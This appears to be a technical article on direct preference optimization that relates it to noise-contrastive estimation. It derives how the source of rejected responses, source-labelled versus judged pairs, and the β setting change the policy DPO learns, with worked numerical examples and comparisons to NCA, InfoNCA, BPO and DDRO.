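# Choosing rejected responses for preference optimization: what statistical estimation theory says

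## Preference pairs, noise samples and the questions theory can answer

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example holds a prompt, a response that a person or another model preferred (the chosen response) and one that lost (the rejected response, or negative). Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the negative. Developers usually use these methods after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good example answers.

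The best-known method, still widely used, is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that DPO needs less computation than methods that generate fresh responses throughout training, works on tasks where no program can check the answer, and provides a better starting point for later reinforcement learning than fine-tuning alone.

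Developers can sample negatives from the model in training, take them from a dataset that other models wrote, or combine the two. Statisticians had already faced a similar choice in noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), which learns a probability distribution by training a classifier to tell its samples from noise. Users of NCE choose the noise, and theorems describe how that choice affects the result. How much of this theory applies to language models depends on what preference optimization and NCE have in common.

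### From a reward to the DPO loss

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response and $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model, or policy, gives the response. Suppose a reward $r(x,y)$ scores how good each response is. DPO starts from an objective that earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback already used:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

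The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed model from which training starts. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it. It is the average, over the new policy's own responses, of the log of the new policy's probability divided by the reference policy's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Rafailov and colleagues want to avoid this because a learned reward is accurate only near the text that people compared, and because the model would lose its variety.

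The objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective for a single prompt equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the optimal policy is $\pi^*$, the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

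Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta=1$, $Z\approx2.79$ and the optimal probabilities are about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal probability of C would be more than 99.9 per cent.

With real text nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because the sum runs over every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ responses of length 100. DPO gets round this with an assumption about how people compare responses. The Bradley-Terry model makes the chance of one response beating another the logistic function of their difference in reward:

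$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In the example C would beat B 73 per cent of the time and A 88 per cent. Now solve the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The $\beta\log Z(x)$ term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the trained model $\pi_\theta$ in the first term gives the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. In the example, B and C have implicit rewards of −0.03 and 0.97 at the optimum. Each is lower than the true reward by $\log Z\approx1.03$, so the difference between them is 1, the same as the difference between the true rewards.

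Putting implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry model and maximizing the likelihood of the observed preferences gives the DPO loss, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the negative:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the loss of a logistic classifier. Its input is the margin between the two implicit rewards, and its task is to predict which response won. The gradient is

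$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight of the pair}}\big(\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}_{\text{push up the chosen}}-\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}_{\text{push down the negative}}\big)\Big].$$

At the first step, the trained model equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight one half. Later, a pair that the model orders correctly with a margin of 2 has weight 0.12, while a pair that it orders incorrectly by the same margin has weight 0.88. Most of the update therefore comes from pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without the weight could make the model degenerate.

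The loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall even while the log-probabilities of both responses drop, provided the negative's drops by more. The choice of negatives determines which log-probabilities the update pushes down and, through the weight, how hard it pushes.

### Learning a distribution from noise

NCE was also developed to avoid a sum that could not be computed. Many statistical models specify only relative probabilities, through a positive function $\phi(u;\alpha)$ with parameters $\alpha$. Turning these into real probabilities means dividing by a normalizing constant $Z(\alpha)$, the sum or integral of $\phi(u;\alpha)$ over every possible $u$. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit parameters, requires computing that constant for every value of $\alpha$ it tries. The constant can't just be left out. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (Gutmann, Kleinegesse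 and Rhodes, 2022) shows this with a bell curve of unknown width, $\phi(x;s)=e^{-x^2/2s^2}$. Without the constant, the best fit to any data is an infinitely wide curve.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, proposed fitting the normalizing constant like any other parameter. The model becomes $\log p_m(u)=\log\phi(u;\alpha)+c$, where $c$ can take any value. Training a classifier can estimate $c$, but maximum likelihood cannot, because raising $c$ raises the likelihood without limit.

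The procedure takes samples from the unknown data distribution $p_d$ and generates $\nu$ times as many from a noise distribution $p_n$ whose density is known. It pools them, keeps a record of which is which, and trains a logistic classifier to recover the labels, with the model built into the classifier:

$$P(\text{data}\mid u)=\frac{p_m(u)}{p_m(u)+\nu\,p_n(u)}=\sigma\big(\log p_m(u)-\log p_n(u)-\log\nu\big).$$

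At any point $u$, data samples occur in proportion to $p_d(u)$ and noise samples in proportion to $\nu\,p_n(u)$. The best possible classifier outputs the true share of data among them, $p_d/(p_d+\nu p_n)$, and the formula gives that share only if $p_m=p_d$. So we can compute the density ratio $p_d/p_n$ from a perfect classifier, and since $p_n$ is known, we can compute $p_d$ too.

Suppose the data are "heads" 80 per cent of the time, the noise is a fair coin, and we draw 1,000 samples of each. About 800 data samples and 500 noise samples come up heads, so the best classifier puts odds of 800 to 500, or 1.6, on a head being data. Multiplying these odds by the known noise probability of 0.5 gives 0.8, the data probability of heads. For tails, the odds are 200 to 500, which gives 0.2. The two estimates add up to one, although the procedure doesn't require it. If $c$ were too large, the model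 would overstate the density of both outcomes and the classifier would mistake too many noise samples for data, raising its loss on those samples. Maximum likelihood uses no noise samples, so it lacks this penalty.

The same holds for continuous models. *Noise-Contrastive Estimation and its Generalizations* (Gutmann, 2016) fits a Gaussian with two free parameters, the precision and a scale parameter $c$, using ten noise samples for each data sample. When the true precision is 1, adding data makes the estimates converge to a precision of 1 and to $c=-\tfrac12\log 2\pi\approx-0.92$, the value that makes the curve integrate to one. *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012), a fuller treatment, runs the same test in five dimensions, with fifteen shape parameters and one scale parameter.

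Gutmann and Hyvärinen credit a textbook by Hastie and colleagues with an earlier discussion of the link between classification and density estimation for normalized models. They proved that estimating by classification also works for unnormalized models, and derived the size of the error. They published a first version in 2009, and their 2012 paper applied the method to layered models of natural images. Language researchers quickly adopted it because predicting a word also requires normalizing over a large vocabulary.

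NCE and DPO both train a logistic classifier on the log of a ratio between a model and a fixed, known distribution, without computing a normalizing constant. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the connection exact for a ranking form of NCE with a single noise sample, where the rejected response is the noise sample. The labels can still differ in meaning, because an NCE label records where a sample came from, while a preference label is supposed to record which response is better.

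### Where the negatives come from

In a source-labelled pair, the response from one source is always the chosen one and the response from the other is always the negative. In a judged pair, a person or a model ranks two existing responses. How a pair is labelled is separate from where its negative comes from, though some combinations are more common than others.

Offline negatives come from a fixed dataset. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes a simple offline pipeline for the models that reason at length before answering. For each of 200,000 prompts, the developers took the chosen response from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the negative from a much smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B. No judge compared the two responses, so these are source-labelled pairs. The team filtered the chosen responses but not the negatives, reasoning that a wrong answer may make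 a useful contrast. They turned to contrasts because further fine-tuning on the large model's responses alone had made their model worse.

On-policy negatives are rejected responses written by the current model. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way. For open-ended requests, the model writes several responses and a separate reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the negative. For mathematics, a program checks the final answers, and the researchers pair a random correct response with a random incorrect one. They skip prompts where the responses are all correct or all incorrect. A copy of the model writes the responses, and it is updated every $s$ training steps. With $s=1$, each batch comes from the latest model, and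 with $s=\infty$, the copy never changes. They also tried values of 5, 10 and 100.

Mixed negatives combine both sources. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes the recipe used for the open model Tülu 3. For most prompts, four models picked at random from a pool each wrote a response. For some prompts, one response came from Tülu's own fine-tuned model and the other from the pool. GPT-4o rated responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated response became the negative. The prompts already used for fine-tuning yielded 96,911 pairs without the fine-tuned model's responses and 19,444 with them. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) instead mixes whole pairs, drawing them with equal probability from the model's own samples and from an existing dataset.

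Papers define "on-policy" differently, which affects how their results should be read. Li and Khashabi count samples from the initial fine-tuned model as on-policy, as does *Tulu 3*, but Lanchantin and colleagues use such samples for their offline condition. The original DPO recipe also drew both responses from the reference policy. Here "on-policy" means sampled from the current model, so a batch generated once from the starting model is on-policy at the first step and becomes less so as training continues. Most on-policy pipelines replace the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones, so a comparison of "on-policy" with "offline" training often changes both responses in the pair.

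### One answer, the right answer, and the price of reaching it

Suppose a developer changes the source of the negatives and the model improves. The change could have helped in three quite different ways.

It may have made the objective identified, meaning that unlimited data would leave only one possible answer. In the example with responses A, B and C, if every pair compares B with C, then with enough comparisons DPO learns that C should be about 1.8 times as probable as B, but it learns nothing about A. Probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 for A, B and C fit perfectly, and so do 0.90, 0.036 and 0.064. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for high-reward responses that the dataset leaves out. Identification also depends on what one wants to learn. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference, so comparisons can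 never identify rewards completely. They can still identify the policy, because rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same optimal policy, as Rafailov and colleagues prove.

Alternatively, the change may have moved the answer closer to the intended one. An estimator is consistent if it reaches the intended answer as data grow without limit, but an objective can have a single answer that is wrong. Curci and colleagues give an example with source-labelled pairs. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 90 per cent of its responses and the smaller in 30 per cent. A rule that looks only for bullet points, and guesses at random when both responses or neither have them, identifies the chosen response 80 per cent of the time. Their formula is one half plus half the difference in rates. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not change that figure,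 so a developer who wanted better reasoning may get bullet points as well, however large the dataset.

The third possibility is that training reached the same answer with less data, which is a gain in efficiency. Averaging all the measurements and averaging only the first half are both consistent ways to estimate a mean, but the second needs twice as many measurements for the same accuracy. Statisticians compare such methods by asymptotic variance, the spread of an estimator around its limit in large samples, scaled by sample size. For normalized models, no unbiased estimator can have a variance below the Cramér-Rao bound. Maximum likelihood reaches this bound in large samples, and NCE can at best match it (Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen, 2022, *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*).

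In NCE the three can be clearly separated. Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove that if some parameter setting fits the data exactly, and the noise can produce everything the data can, then under mild technical conditions the estimator is consistent for any such noise distribution. The choice of noise then affects only efficiency. For language models, both the exact fit and the noise coverage are doubtful. Changing the negatives can alter what the pairs cover or which answer the objective favours, and one can't tell which of these happened from a higher benchmark score alone.

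## When the DPO loss is a noise-contrastive estimator

The NCE classifier described above takes one sample at a time and estimates whether it is data or noise. In ranking NCE, the classifier instead receives a group of samples, exactly one of which is data, and has to identify that one. When the group has two samples, the loss has the same form as the DPO loss.

### From ranking NCE to the DPO loss

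Fix a prompt $x$. Draw one response from a data distribution $p_d(\cdot\mid x)$ and another from a noise distribution $\mu(\cdot\mid x)$, shuffle them, and call them $a$ and $b$. If $a$ is the data sample, the probability of this draw is $p_d(a)\,\mu(b)$. If $b$ is, it is $p_d(b)\,\mu(a)$. The shuffle makes the two cases equally likely in advance, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(a\text{ is data}\mid a,b)=\frac{p_d(a)\,\mu(b)}{p_d(a)\,\mu(b)+p_d(b)\,\mu(a)}=\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_d(a)}{\mu(a)}-\log\frac{p_d(b)}{\mu(b)}\Big).$$

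The data distribution is unknown, so a model has to stand in for it. Chen, Liu and colleagues choose

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_\theta(x)}\,\mu(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $Z_\theta(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing by $\mu$ and taking the log leaves $\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\log Z_\theta(x)$, the implicit reward minus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels in the difference between $a$ and $b$, and the classifier's probability becomes $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,a)-\hat r_\theta(x,b))$. Now call the data sample $y_w$ and the noise sample $y_l$. The negative log of the probability of the correct answer is $-\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l))$, which is the DPO loss.

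With $M$ noise samples the same steps give a classifier over $M+1$ candidates:

$$-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_0)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{M}e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_i)}}.$$

The sum in the denominator estimates $Z_\theta(x)$ up to a factor. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore interpret negatives as samples for estimating a normalizing constant, and they use that interpretation to build a method for choosing better negatives.

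Unlike ordinary NCE, the DPO loss never evaluates the noise density $\mu$, because $\mu$ is also a factor of the model $p_\theta$ and cancels. This is convenient because a developer often has another model's responses but not their probabilities. However, because of that factor, the loss fits $p_\theta$ to the data rather than the language model $\pi_\theta$. The two distributions coincide if $\beta=1$ and the negatives come from the reference policy. Otherwise, $\pi_\theta$ can differ from the distribution fitted to the data.

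The gap can be large. Suppose the data samples come from the optimal policy $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, as in the derivation by Chen, Liu and colleagues, and the negatives come from the reference policy. A perfect fit makes $p_\theta$ equal to $\pi^*$, so the language model is $\pi_\theta\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta^2}$. With $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is $100r$ instead of $10r$, and the trained model overshoots the policy that supplied its chosen responses.

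### Source-labelled pairs: new negatives, new answer

Source-labelled pairs match the ranking NCE set-up exactly if the two responses are independent given the prompt. The chosen distribution $\pi_w$ plays the part of the data and the rejected distribution $\pi_l$ plays the part of the noise. Setting $p_\theta=\pi_w$ and $\mu=\pi_l$ and solving for the language model gives

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

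Pan and colleagues prove this result directly by differentiating the DPO loss with respect to the probability of each response and showing that the derivative is zero at this policy. They assume independence and a model flexible enough to represent the solution, but they need no assumption about how people form preferences, because nobody expresses a preference. The formula from Bayes' rule shows that the labels still follow a Bradley-Terry model, with the reward $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$. Pan and colleagues also show that the same policy solves the usual KL-penalized objective for this reward.

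The reward that DPO learns depends on the rejected responses as much as on the chosen ones. In noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), the classifier subtracts the log density of the noise, so changing the noise distribution doesn't change the target. DPO doesn't correct for the distribution of rejected responses in this way, so changing that distribution changes the reward it learns.

This example uses the same reference policy as before, and the chosen responses come from a source that produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The table shows the policy that minimizes the DPO loss with unlimited data.

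| Source of negatives (A, B, C) | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| Uniform (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 1 | 0.345 | 0.310 | 0.345 |
| The chosen source (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| A source that favours C more (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 1 | 0.682 | 0.205 | 0.114 |
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.184 | 0.767 |
| Reference policy | 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 |

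With $\beta=1$ and reference negatives, the reference policy cancels and the trained model reproduces the chosen source. For uniform negatives, the products of the reference and chosen probabilities are 0.10, 0.09 and 0.10, and dividing by their sum gives the second row. If the chosen and rejected responses come from the same source, the ratio of their probabilities is one everywhere and the model stays at the reference policy. In the fourth row, training makes C rarer than it was at the start, even though the chosen source produces C half the time, because the negatives contain C even more often.

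Lowering $\beta$ raises the ratio to a higher power. With $\beta=0.5$, the trained policy produces C 77 per cent of the time, although the chosen source produces it only half the time. Pan and colleagues note that practitioners often set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1, which corresponds to powers between 10 and 33. In practice, training stops long before the policy becomes that extreme, but the formula shows the direction in which it moves.

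This worsens the problem in the earlier bullet-point example. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 90 per cent of its responses, the smaller model uses them in 30 per cent, and the two models are otherwise the same. The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is 3 for responses with bullet points and 1/7 for those without, so at $\beta=1$ training multiplies the odds of bullet points by 21. A reference policy that used them half the time would then use them 95 per cent of the time, more often than the larger model it was supposed to learn from.

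Pan and colleagues conclude from their formula that the quality of the chosen responses matters most and that the negatives may matter much less. The formula supports this conclusion for some pairs of sources and contradicts it for others. They argue that two rejected distributions can differ widely where $\pi_w$ is small and still lead to similar policies, since the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is small in both cases. This argument holds if the negative source produces those responses reasonably often. If the chosen source gives a response with probability 0.001, it hardly matters whether the negative source gives it with probability 0.1 or 0.05. But if the negative source gives it with probability 0.0001, the ratio is 10, and at $\beta=0.1$ the formula multiplies the response's weight by $10^{10}$. Even for responses that are common in both sources, a 10 per cent change in $\pi_l$ changes the weight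 by a factor of about 2.6 at that $\beta$.

### Judged pairs: new negatives, same answer

Suppose the pair $\{a,b\}$ appears in a judged dataset with frequency $m$, and $a$ wins with probability $p$. Writing $d$ for the margin $\hat r_\theta(x,a)-\hat r_\theta(x,b)$, this pair adds

$$-m\,\big[\,p\log\sigma(d)+(1-p)\log\sigma(-d)\,\big]$$

to the expected loss. The minimum is at $\sigma(d)=p$, whatever the value of $m$. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, $p=\sigma(r(x,a)-r(x,b))$, so the best margin is the true difference in reward. The policy $\pi^*$ achieves this for every pair at once, and no other policy does if every response has a positive chance of appearing alongside every other.

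How often a pair appears affects how accurately its margin can be estimated from a finite dataset, but it does not change the optimum. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy is (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) whether the responses come from the reference policy, a uniform distribution or two unrelated models. This assumes the Bradley-Terry model is correct, and a later section covers what happens when it isn't.

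The source-labelled formula can give the wrong policy for a judged dataset if $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are set to the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. Suppose both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, and when the same response is drawn twice, each copy is equally likely to be chosen. The chosen responses then have the distribution (0.355, 0.342, 0.304) and the rejected ones (0.645, 0.258, 0.096). The formula gives (0.21, 0.30, 0.49), which is not the policy that DPO learns.

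The error comes from assuming that the chosen and rejected responses are independent. A judge compares two particular responses, so the rejected response provides information about the chosen one. A beats C in 2.4 per cent of these pairs, but would do so in 3.4 per cent if the chosen and rejected responses were drawn independently from their separate distributions. Those two distributions don't record which responses were compared with each other. Without that record, the Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish a strong response from one that was compared with weak ones. Pan and colleagues state that their formula and the Bradley-Terry solution agree only in certain cases.

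Source-labelled and judge-labelled pairs can contain the same text and still train a model differently. In the source-labelled example with reference negatives, 16 per cent of pairs have a negative with a higher reward than the chosen response, such as C rejected in favour of A. A judge would usually reverse those labels, but source-labelling keeps them, so the model learns how the two sources differ, whether or not the differences are improvements. Replacing the smaller model in the Olmo 3 recipe would therefore change the reward that DPO optimizes, whereas replacing one of the models in the Tülu 3 pool would, with an ideal judge, change only which comparisons the dataset contains.

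### Ranking losses and binary losses

For a distribution that depends on a prompt or context, the choice between the ranking loss and the original binary loss of NCE affects whether the estimator is consistent. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, analysed both for models of the form

$$p(y\mid x;\theta)=\frac{e^{s(x,y;\theta)}}{Z(x;\theta)},$$

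where $s$ is a score. NCE can learn a single normalizing constant, but a conditional model has a separate one for every context. In language modelling the number of contexts grows exponentially with their length, so learning a parameter for each is hopeless.

The ranking loss compares responses to the same context, so the constant cancels. Ma and Collins prove that ranking NCE is consistent for any number of noise samples if some parameter setting fits the data and every label has positive probability under the noise distribution. Binary NCE also requires the normalizing constant at the correct parameters to be the same for every context. Ma and Collins use a noise distribution that does not depend on the context, but the ranking result does not require this because the derivation above works one prompt at a time.

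A small example from Ma and Collins shows how the binary method fails. There are two equally common contexts and two labels. A parameter $\theta_1$ gives the weight of the first label in the first context, and $\theta_2$ gives the weight of the other three combinations. The true values are 1 and 3, so the labels have probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 in the first context and 1/2 each in the second. The ranking loss uses only the ratio within each context, and the true parameters fit both. The binary loss fits absolute probabilities, so $\theta_2$ has to represent 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2. With uniform noise, $\theta_2$ converges to their average, 7/12. The model then gives the first label in the first context a probability of 30 per cent instead of 25, and neither more data nor more noise samples will correct the error.

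In simulations with 100 labels, Ma and Collins found that binary NCE without a constant for each context ended with a KL divergence from the true distribution of 0.19 for 100 contexts and 0.26 for 400. The ranking method's error did not grow with the number of contexts. But they also trained neural language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text. With 1,600 noise words per example, their largest model reached a perplexity (lower is better) of 75.9 with the binary loss, 77.5 with the ranking loss and 78.4 with maximum likelihood. They suggest that the network was flexible enough to keep its normalizing constants nearly equal across contexts. Adding a penalty that encouraged this lowered perplexity to 75.0 with the ranking loss and 75.7 with the binary loss.

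The ranking and binary classification methods both approach the efficiency of maximum likelihood as the number of noise samples $K$ grows. The gap in mean squared error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt K$ for ranking and $1/K$ for binary classification. These bounds hold only above some minimum $K$, so they may not apply to DPO, which uses one negative per pair.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, brought both losses to preference optimization. Their methods use $K$ responses to each prompt, with a numerical reward $r_i$ for each. InfoNCA, the ranking method, minimizes

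$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}\,\log\frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)}}.$$

The first factor is a soft label that divides weight among the responses according to their rewards. The temperature $\alpha$ controls how evenly the weight is divided. With two responses and $\alpha$ approaching zero, the response with the higher reward receives all the weight and the loss becomes the DPO loss.

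The derivation of InfoNCA assumes that one response comes from the optimal policy and the rest from the reference policy, but the resulting loss does not require this. Its labels depend only on the rewards within the group, so a model that sets $\hat r_\theta=r/\alpha+C(x)$ fits every group perfectly, wherever the responses came from. InfoNCA therefore behaves like DPO on judged pairs. This matters for the main experiments, which used UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt from various language models. The policy that minimizes the loss is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/(\alpha\beta)}$, normalized, which matches the stated target, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\alpha}$, only for $\beta=1$.

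NCA, the binary method, is meant to stop the probability of the chosen response from falling during training, as it can under DPO. It classifies single responses as coming from the optimal policy or the reference policy, which fixes the absolute value of the implicit reward. At its theoretical optimum, the best response is never less likely than it was under the reference policy. But the implicit reward must be self-normalized, meaning that $e^{\hat r_\theta}$ must average one over the reference policy's responses to each prompt. Ma and Collins identified this extra assumption for binary NCE.

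With $\beta=1$, every language model satisfies the assumption, because the average of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over reference responses is the sum of $\pi_\theta$ over all responses, which is one. With $\beta$ below one, the average of $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\beta$ drops below one as soon as the model moves away from the reference policy, so only the reference policy satisfies the assumption. In the running example with $\beta=0.5$ and reference negatives, a perfect binary classifier would need to assign the three responses 0.08, 0.30 and 1.25, which are not valid probabilities. DPO rescales these to (0.05, 0.18, 0.77) without changing its loss, because the margins stay the same. The binary loss does change with the scale, and its minimum over language models is at about (0.07, 0.24, 0.68).

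With judged pairs, the version of NCA for two responses also treats the source of negatives differently from DPO. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_l),$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the two implicit rewards. The chosen response counts once as data, and both responses count as noise with half weight. If a response wins a share $q$ of its comparisons, the best value of $e^{\hat r}$ for it is $2q$, leaving normalization aside. That share depends on the opponents. When both responses come from the reference policy and $\beta=1$, NCA learns the distribution of chosen responses, (0.355, 0.342, 0.304) in the example, while DPO learns (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). Weaker opponents would raise the win rates and change NCA's target, even with a perfect Bradley-Terry judge.

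NCA nonetheless did better than DPO in the reasoning experiments. Chen, He and colleagues trained two models on UltraInteract, a dataset of paired solutions to reasoning problems, and averaged their scores over eight mathematics, coding and reasoning benchmarks. Mistral-7B went from 24.5 to 25.5 with DPO and to 35.7 with NCA. The larger Mixtral-8×7B fell from 56.3 to 50.1 with DPO and rose to 57.9 with NCA. The probability of chosen responses fell under DPO and rose under NCA. The researchers think this explains the difference in scores, since the chosen response to a reasoning problem is often the correct answer. The comparison can't isolate that cause, because the two losses have different target policies even when $\beta$ is the same.

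Mistral-7B was trained on UltraFeedback, which has rewards for four responses to each prompt, and evaluated on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades out of 10. It scored 7.63 with InfoNCA, 7.52 with NCA and 7.34 with DPO on one pair per prompt. Using all six possible pairs raised the DPO score only to 7.38, so the extra negatives helped more when the loss also used their rewards.

### Estimating ratios directly

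DPO on source-labelled pairs learns a ratio of two distributions, and statisticians have many losses for that task besides the logistic one. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, used them to build a family of methods called Bregman preference optimization (BPO). They start from a property of the policy that minimizes the DPO loss:

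$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\left(\frac{p(a\succ b\mid x)}{p(b\succ a\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The last factor contains the odds that $a$ beats $b$ in the data. These ratios, taken over all pairs, determine the policy without a reward model or normalizing constant. The odds come from the judge for judged pairs, and are $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$ to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$ for independent source-labelled pairs. Substituting the source-labelled odds recovers the formula of Pan and colleagues. BPO therefore adds no condition on where negatives come from, and its result still depends on which kind of pair is used.

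BPO fits the odds by minimizing a Bregman divergence, which measures the gap, at the true ratio, between a convex function $h$ and its tangent line at the model's ratio. Each suitable $h$ gives a different loss, and one choice gives DPO. Kim and colleagues prove that all of these losses have the same optimal policy if the model is flexible enough. For any single pair, the losses also push the margin in the same direction and differ only in the weight they give the pair. At margins of 2 and −2, DPO's weights are 0.12 and 0.88, while those of KLIEP, another loss in the family, are 1.14 and 8.39. KLIEP keeps increasing the margin on pairs that the model already orders correctly, however large that margin becomes.

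Since the optimum is the same, any practical gain must come from limited capacity or incomplete training, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. With their preferred version of BPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a 55.9 per cent win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following test that corrects for response length. In dialogue experiments with a smaller model, BPO achieved a higher win rate and more varied responses than DPO.

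*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) proposed a method, DDRO, that doesn't need paired responses. It uses one set of responses that people labelled good, with distribution $p^+$, and another they labelled bad, with distribution $p^-$. The goal is to make the language model equal to $p^+$ without assuming the Bradley-Terry model or any other model of preference. DDRO also minimizes a Bregman divergence, but it estimates the ratio $p^-/p^+$.

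To turn that ratio into a policy, Higuchi and Suzuki assume that people labelled responses from the reference policy itself:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}=t\,p^++(1-t)\,p^-,$$

where $t$ is the share labelled good. DDRO thus assumes much more about its negatives than DPO does. They have to be the reference policy's own rejected responses, and a dataset written by other models will generally violate the equation. In the running example, uniform negatives are impossible for any $t$. The reference policy gives A half the time, and no mixture of 0.2 and one third can reach 0.5. If $p^+$ is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), then $t$ can be at most 0.4, because the good responses cannot contain more of C than the reference policy produced. At that limit the negatives would have to be 70 per cent A, 30 per cent B and never C.

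DDRO also assumes that $t$ is the same for every prompt. A model that solves nearly every easy problem and few hard ones would violate this assumption. If the conditions hold, driving the Bregman loss to its minimum recovers $p^+$, the reference policy restricted to responses people approve of. Higuchi and Suzuki add a KL penalty to keep the model from losing existing capabilities, and any fixed positive penalty leaves the optimum somewhat short of $p^+$. In their benchmarks, DDRO matched or beat other methods for unpaired data. When they split paired datasets into separate good and bad responses, it came close to DPO or surpassed it.

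## What the pairs must cover for the objective to have one answer

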